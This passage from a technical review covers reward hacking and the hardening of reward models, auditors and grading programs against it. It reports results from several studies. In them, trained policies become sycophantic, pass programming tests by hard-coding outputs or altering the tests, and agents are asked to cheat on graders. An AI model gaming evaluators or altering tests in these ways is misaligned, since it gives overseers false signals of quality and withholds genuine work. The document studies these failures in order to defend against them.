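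Hardening did not reduce overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The score went from 83.3% to 84.0%, with small losses on ordinary chat and safety and gains on difficult chat and reasoning. The main drawback was computation, which tripled from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another. A third round of hardening brought little benefit.

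### Reward models hardened against edited text

Tamber and colleagues used much simpler attacks for hardening. For each response y in the training data, they made one small edit to get y′, then added a penalty to the usual loss if the edit had raised the score:

w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

The weight w sets how strong the hardening is. Three methods edited the text by randomly changing characters and words, using gradients to choose token swaps, or inserting an unrelated sentence. A fourth shifted the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. A combined version used all four.

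The table shows how often attacks succeeded against reward models with 3 billion parameters, using the large search described earlier for the three kinds of edit. Inserting a sentence counted as a success if it raised the score of a good response. Accuracy is the average over two sets of human-preference comparisons.

| Hardening | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
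|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Gradient-guided swaps, medium | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Gradient-guided swaps, strong | 30.3% | 42.0% | 89.7% | 1.04% | 62.8% |
| Inserted sentences, medium | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combined, medium | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Hardening worked best against the attacks the models had trained on. None had trained on plausible swaps, in which another language model proposes the new tokens. That attack still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined version, though it needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. A policy also writes plausible text, so this attack is probably the most relevant one for training a policy.

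The training test described earlier lasted one pass through the prompts and also included hardened reward models with 8 billion parameters. Policies trained on the hardened models drifted less from their starting point, measured by KL divergence per token, and stronger hardening reduced the drift further. Gemini 3 Flash also preferred these policies' responses. Less drift alone would not show an improvement, because a reward model that barely distinguished between responses would have the same effect.

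| Comparison | KL penalty weight | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium hardening against none | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| Medium hardening against none | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% |
| Strong hardening against none | 0.01 | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Strong hardening against none | 0.02 | 45.8% | 38.9% |
| Strong hardening against medium | 0.01 | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Strong hardening against medium | 0.02 | 43.2% | 42.1% |

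Accuracy was 66.9% with no hardening, 67.8% with medium hardening and 67.1% with strong hardening. The gains over no hardening are small but statistically significant, while the differences between medium and strong hardening are not significant. If the reward model's lack of resistance to attack limited these policies, strong hardening should have done better than medium. However, Tamber and colleagues attacked only the smaller reward models, and they did not continue training until the unhardened one failed.

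### A detector trained against a hacking policy

Adv-RM can find only errors on which two reward models disagree, so it misses those that both learned from the same data. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for exploits inside a single reward model instead. They leave the reward model frozen and train two other networks. The Hacker is a policy that tries to score highly. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

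r + λ·log A,

less a KL penalty. It therefore gains by scoring highly and loses when the Auditor suspects it.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good. Beigi and colleagues rate each one by

S = (1 − C)·G.

G is the amount by which the response outscores the human-preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the response's activations align with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer scores 3 and the Hacker's response scores 7, then G is 2. With C = 0.2, the response gets a rating of 1.6 and looks like an exploit. With C = 0.9, the rating is 0.2, since the response seems to score highly for the usual reasons.

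In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen too, and a new policy trains on the reward r·A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate that a response is genuine and γ sets the severity of the penalty. The formula assumes positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it. On a test of high-scoring responses, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. At γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

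The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing programming tests by hard-coding outputs or altering the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Programs correct on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
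| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

These gains came in ordinary training, with almost no loss of performance. The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative, because both methods used the Hacker's responses. Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to real-time detection, whereas retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor wasn't updated during this stage either. More likely, a separate network trained only to recognize exploits learns more from the same examples than a reward model that also has to judge quality.

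Freezing the Auditor rests on their assumption that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than a Hacker trying to evade detection does. The results support this for the length of these runs. Making the Hacker more evasive by doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 only slightly reduced sycophancy (from 36.4% to 34.9%) and gaming (from 18.4% to 17.5%), while helpfulness fell from 78.6 to 73.9. As in the other two studies, strengthening the attack beyond a moderate level did not clearly produce a better policy.

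The detector's error rates are harder to determine. On three tasks, it misclassified between 4% and 9% of both genuine responses and exploits, but its AUROC was only 0.79 to 0.84. Error rates that low would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same responses, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit protects against others. They compared their method with ordinary training, but their method includes a KL penalty as well as the Auditor. The table therefore includes a row for a KL penalty alone. That row comes from their main results for Llama-2-7B, where the starting figures match those in the transfer test.

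| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| No Auditor, KL penalty | 57.6% | 271 | 47.9% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Excessive length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Protection transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length. An Auditor trained on either did no better against gaming than the KL penalty alone, and one trained on gaming did only slightly better than the penalty against the other two. This fits the Auditor's detection results, which were not far above chance when it was trained on gaming and tested on the other two, or the reverse. Exploitation transferred more readily than protection. A Hacker trained only on gaming was sycophantic 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although it was never rewarded for sycophancy.

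### Improvements without an attacker

Some methods produce similar gains without any adversarial search. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models to keep the sum of the scores in each batch near zero, which discourages extreme scores. Using these models in policy training shortened responses by 40% and raised the win rate on a public benchmark by 7%. Ackermann and colleagues kept the evaluator unchanged and added gradient regularization to the policy's training. With it, a weaker LLM judge gave the same result as a stronger judge without regularization.

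*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model after it has been trained. The model's score is w·h, where h is the vector of activations before the last layer and w is a vector of weights. The method uses a few pairs of good and hacked responses to estimate the directions in which hacking changes h, then removes the part of w that lies along them, so moving h in those directions no longer changes the score. The edit improved eight reward models on tests of hacked responses and preserved their general ability, but the tests used fixed examples rather than a policy that can find new hacks.

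Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that training depends mainly on the sign of each sampled response's advantage, since the sign decides whether the response becomes more or less likely. They calculate how far w would have to move to reverse it:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is now the advantage and h̄ is the group's average activation vector. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the assumed size of the reward model's error. Suppose that two responses both have an advantage of 1, but one lies 10 units from the group's average activations and the other 50. With ε = 0.01, their weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so the more unusual response has less influence. In most of the settings that Ono and colleagues tested, this gave better policies than the competing methods.

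Their standard is much narrower than worst-case robustness. The evaluator only has to judge correctly whether each response the policy samples is better or worse than the others in its group. Meeting this standard is not quite enough, because if every response in a group uses the same exploit, these comparisons can all be correct while the group as a whole is bad.

### Four tests for an evaluator

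Developers can measure an evaluator's accuracy on fixed examples, attack it with gradients, audit it for likely flaws, or do a trial run of training a policy against it. Each test would reveal something different about the evaluator in the four-response example, which overrates a confident wrong solution by 4 points and a gibberish string by 20.

| Test | Confident wrong solution, base probability 10% | Gibberish, base probability one in a million |
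|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 ordinary responses | About 100 examples | 0.1% chance of an example |
| Gradient attack | Easily overlooked, since gibberish scores higher | Found by a good enough search |
| Audit with 4,000 samples | Propensity measured accurately, if the pattern is on the list | 0.4% chance of an example |
| Trial run with 76,800 responses | Sampled from the first step | About 7% chance of an example, if its probability stays the same |

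Accuracy on fixed examples is the easiest test to run, and it shows whether an evaluator can recognize good work at all. But it misses anything rare in the examples, and evaluators with nearly the same accuracy can behave very differently in training. Adv-RM's score on RewardBench differed from the ordinary reward model's by only 0.7 points, yet training with Adv-RM remained stable for two to three times as long.

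A gradient attack can reveal errors far outside ordinary text, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was too weak or too restricted. When Tamber and colleagues used simple edits to attack a hardened document-retrieval model, they succeeded 9% of the time with a small search and 78% with a larger one. The attack may also be the wrong kind. Tiwari and colleagues' gradient attack failed against a process reward model, which then gave its maximum score to an empty opening sentence in training.

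An audit of exposure, by contrast, takes account of the policy that will train against the evaluator. It also takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues spent about 12 GPU-hours on their audits, whereas a single main training run took 4.8 hours on a larger GPU. They used the same approach to rule out Qwen3.8-27B as a judge for their experiments. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and every other string on at most 0.4%, which meant fewer than 0.17 rewarded samples per step. That result covers only the 14 patterns on their list. An audit would miss exploits that nobody had thought of, that take over late in training, or that a model works out by reasoning about its grader.

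A trial run needs no list, and it searches the same way as the real run. It can still miss a flaw by chance, as the large differences between random seeds showed, or because it is too short or uses a weaker policy. It also needs a separate measure of quality, and a stronger model's grades may not be enough, as the stock refusals showed. For an evaluator used in training, the most direct test is several trial runs with human inspection, and an audit can show beforehand which patterns to watch for. A gradient attack is more useful when somebody will search for the evaluator's worst errors.

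### Training signals and filters

How much an evaluator's error matters depends on how its verdict is used. In training, one wrong reward changes the policy slightly, and other samples may reverse the change. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the judge had wrongly rewarded each exploited pattern between 234 and 804 times before it counted as exploited. A pattern rewarded only a few times never gained enough weight to matter. If the same judge were instead used as a filter to stop a finished model from releasing instructions for a biological weapon, the first wrong acceptance could be a disaster, even if the model itself did not change.

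Deployment also produces far more outputs than training. A training run of 76,800 samples would probably miss a one-in-a-million response, but a deployed model that gives a billion responses would produce it about 1,000 times, and a filter that catches 99% of them would let about 10 through. If people are trying to get past the filter, the low base probability no longer offers protection, because they can look for prompts that make such a response likely. An attacker whose attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

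Recent work on automatic graders for software agents shows how much the two standards can differ. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, alternate between attacking and repairing a grading program for up to 15 rounds. They moved the program to a separate environment that the agent could not alter, and let Luna read the program's code during attacks. They then asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat on 102 tasks.

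| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without further information | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grading program's code | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 91.2% |

This could be a large improvement for training. If an agent attempted such attacks equally often before and after hardening, its exposure would fall by a factor of almost six. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work, and hardening would protect much less against an agent that learned to find the code, as the third row shows. Even the protection in the second row would be unacceptable for a filter against disasters.

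Rejecting good outputs can also do more harm in training than in a filter for rare disasters. When Zeng and colleagues stopped checking that repairs still accepted honest solutions, the success rate of attacks with access to the code fell to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. In training, a grader like that would withhold reward from much of the work it is supposed to encourage. A filter for rare disasters could reasonably accept more false rejections in exchange for fewer successful attacks, since a wrongly blocked response may only need human review.

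The distinction depends on the kind of error, so some training is high-stakes. An agent that trains with access to real computer systems can do lasting damage in a single attempt, whatever reward it receives afterwards, but a filter that only removes badly formatted answers can tolerate many mistakes. None of the hardened evaluators described here meets the worst-case standard, which is most justified where one error can cause a disaster and somebody, or the model itself, may be searching for that error.
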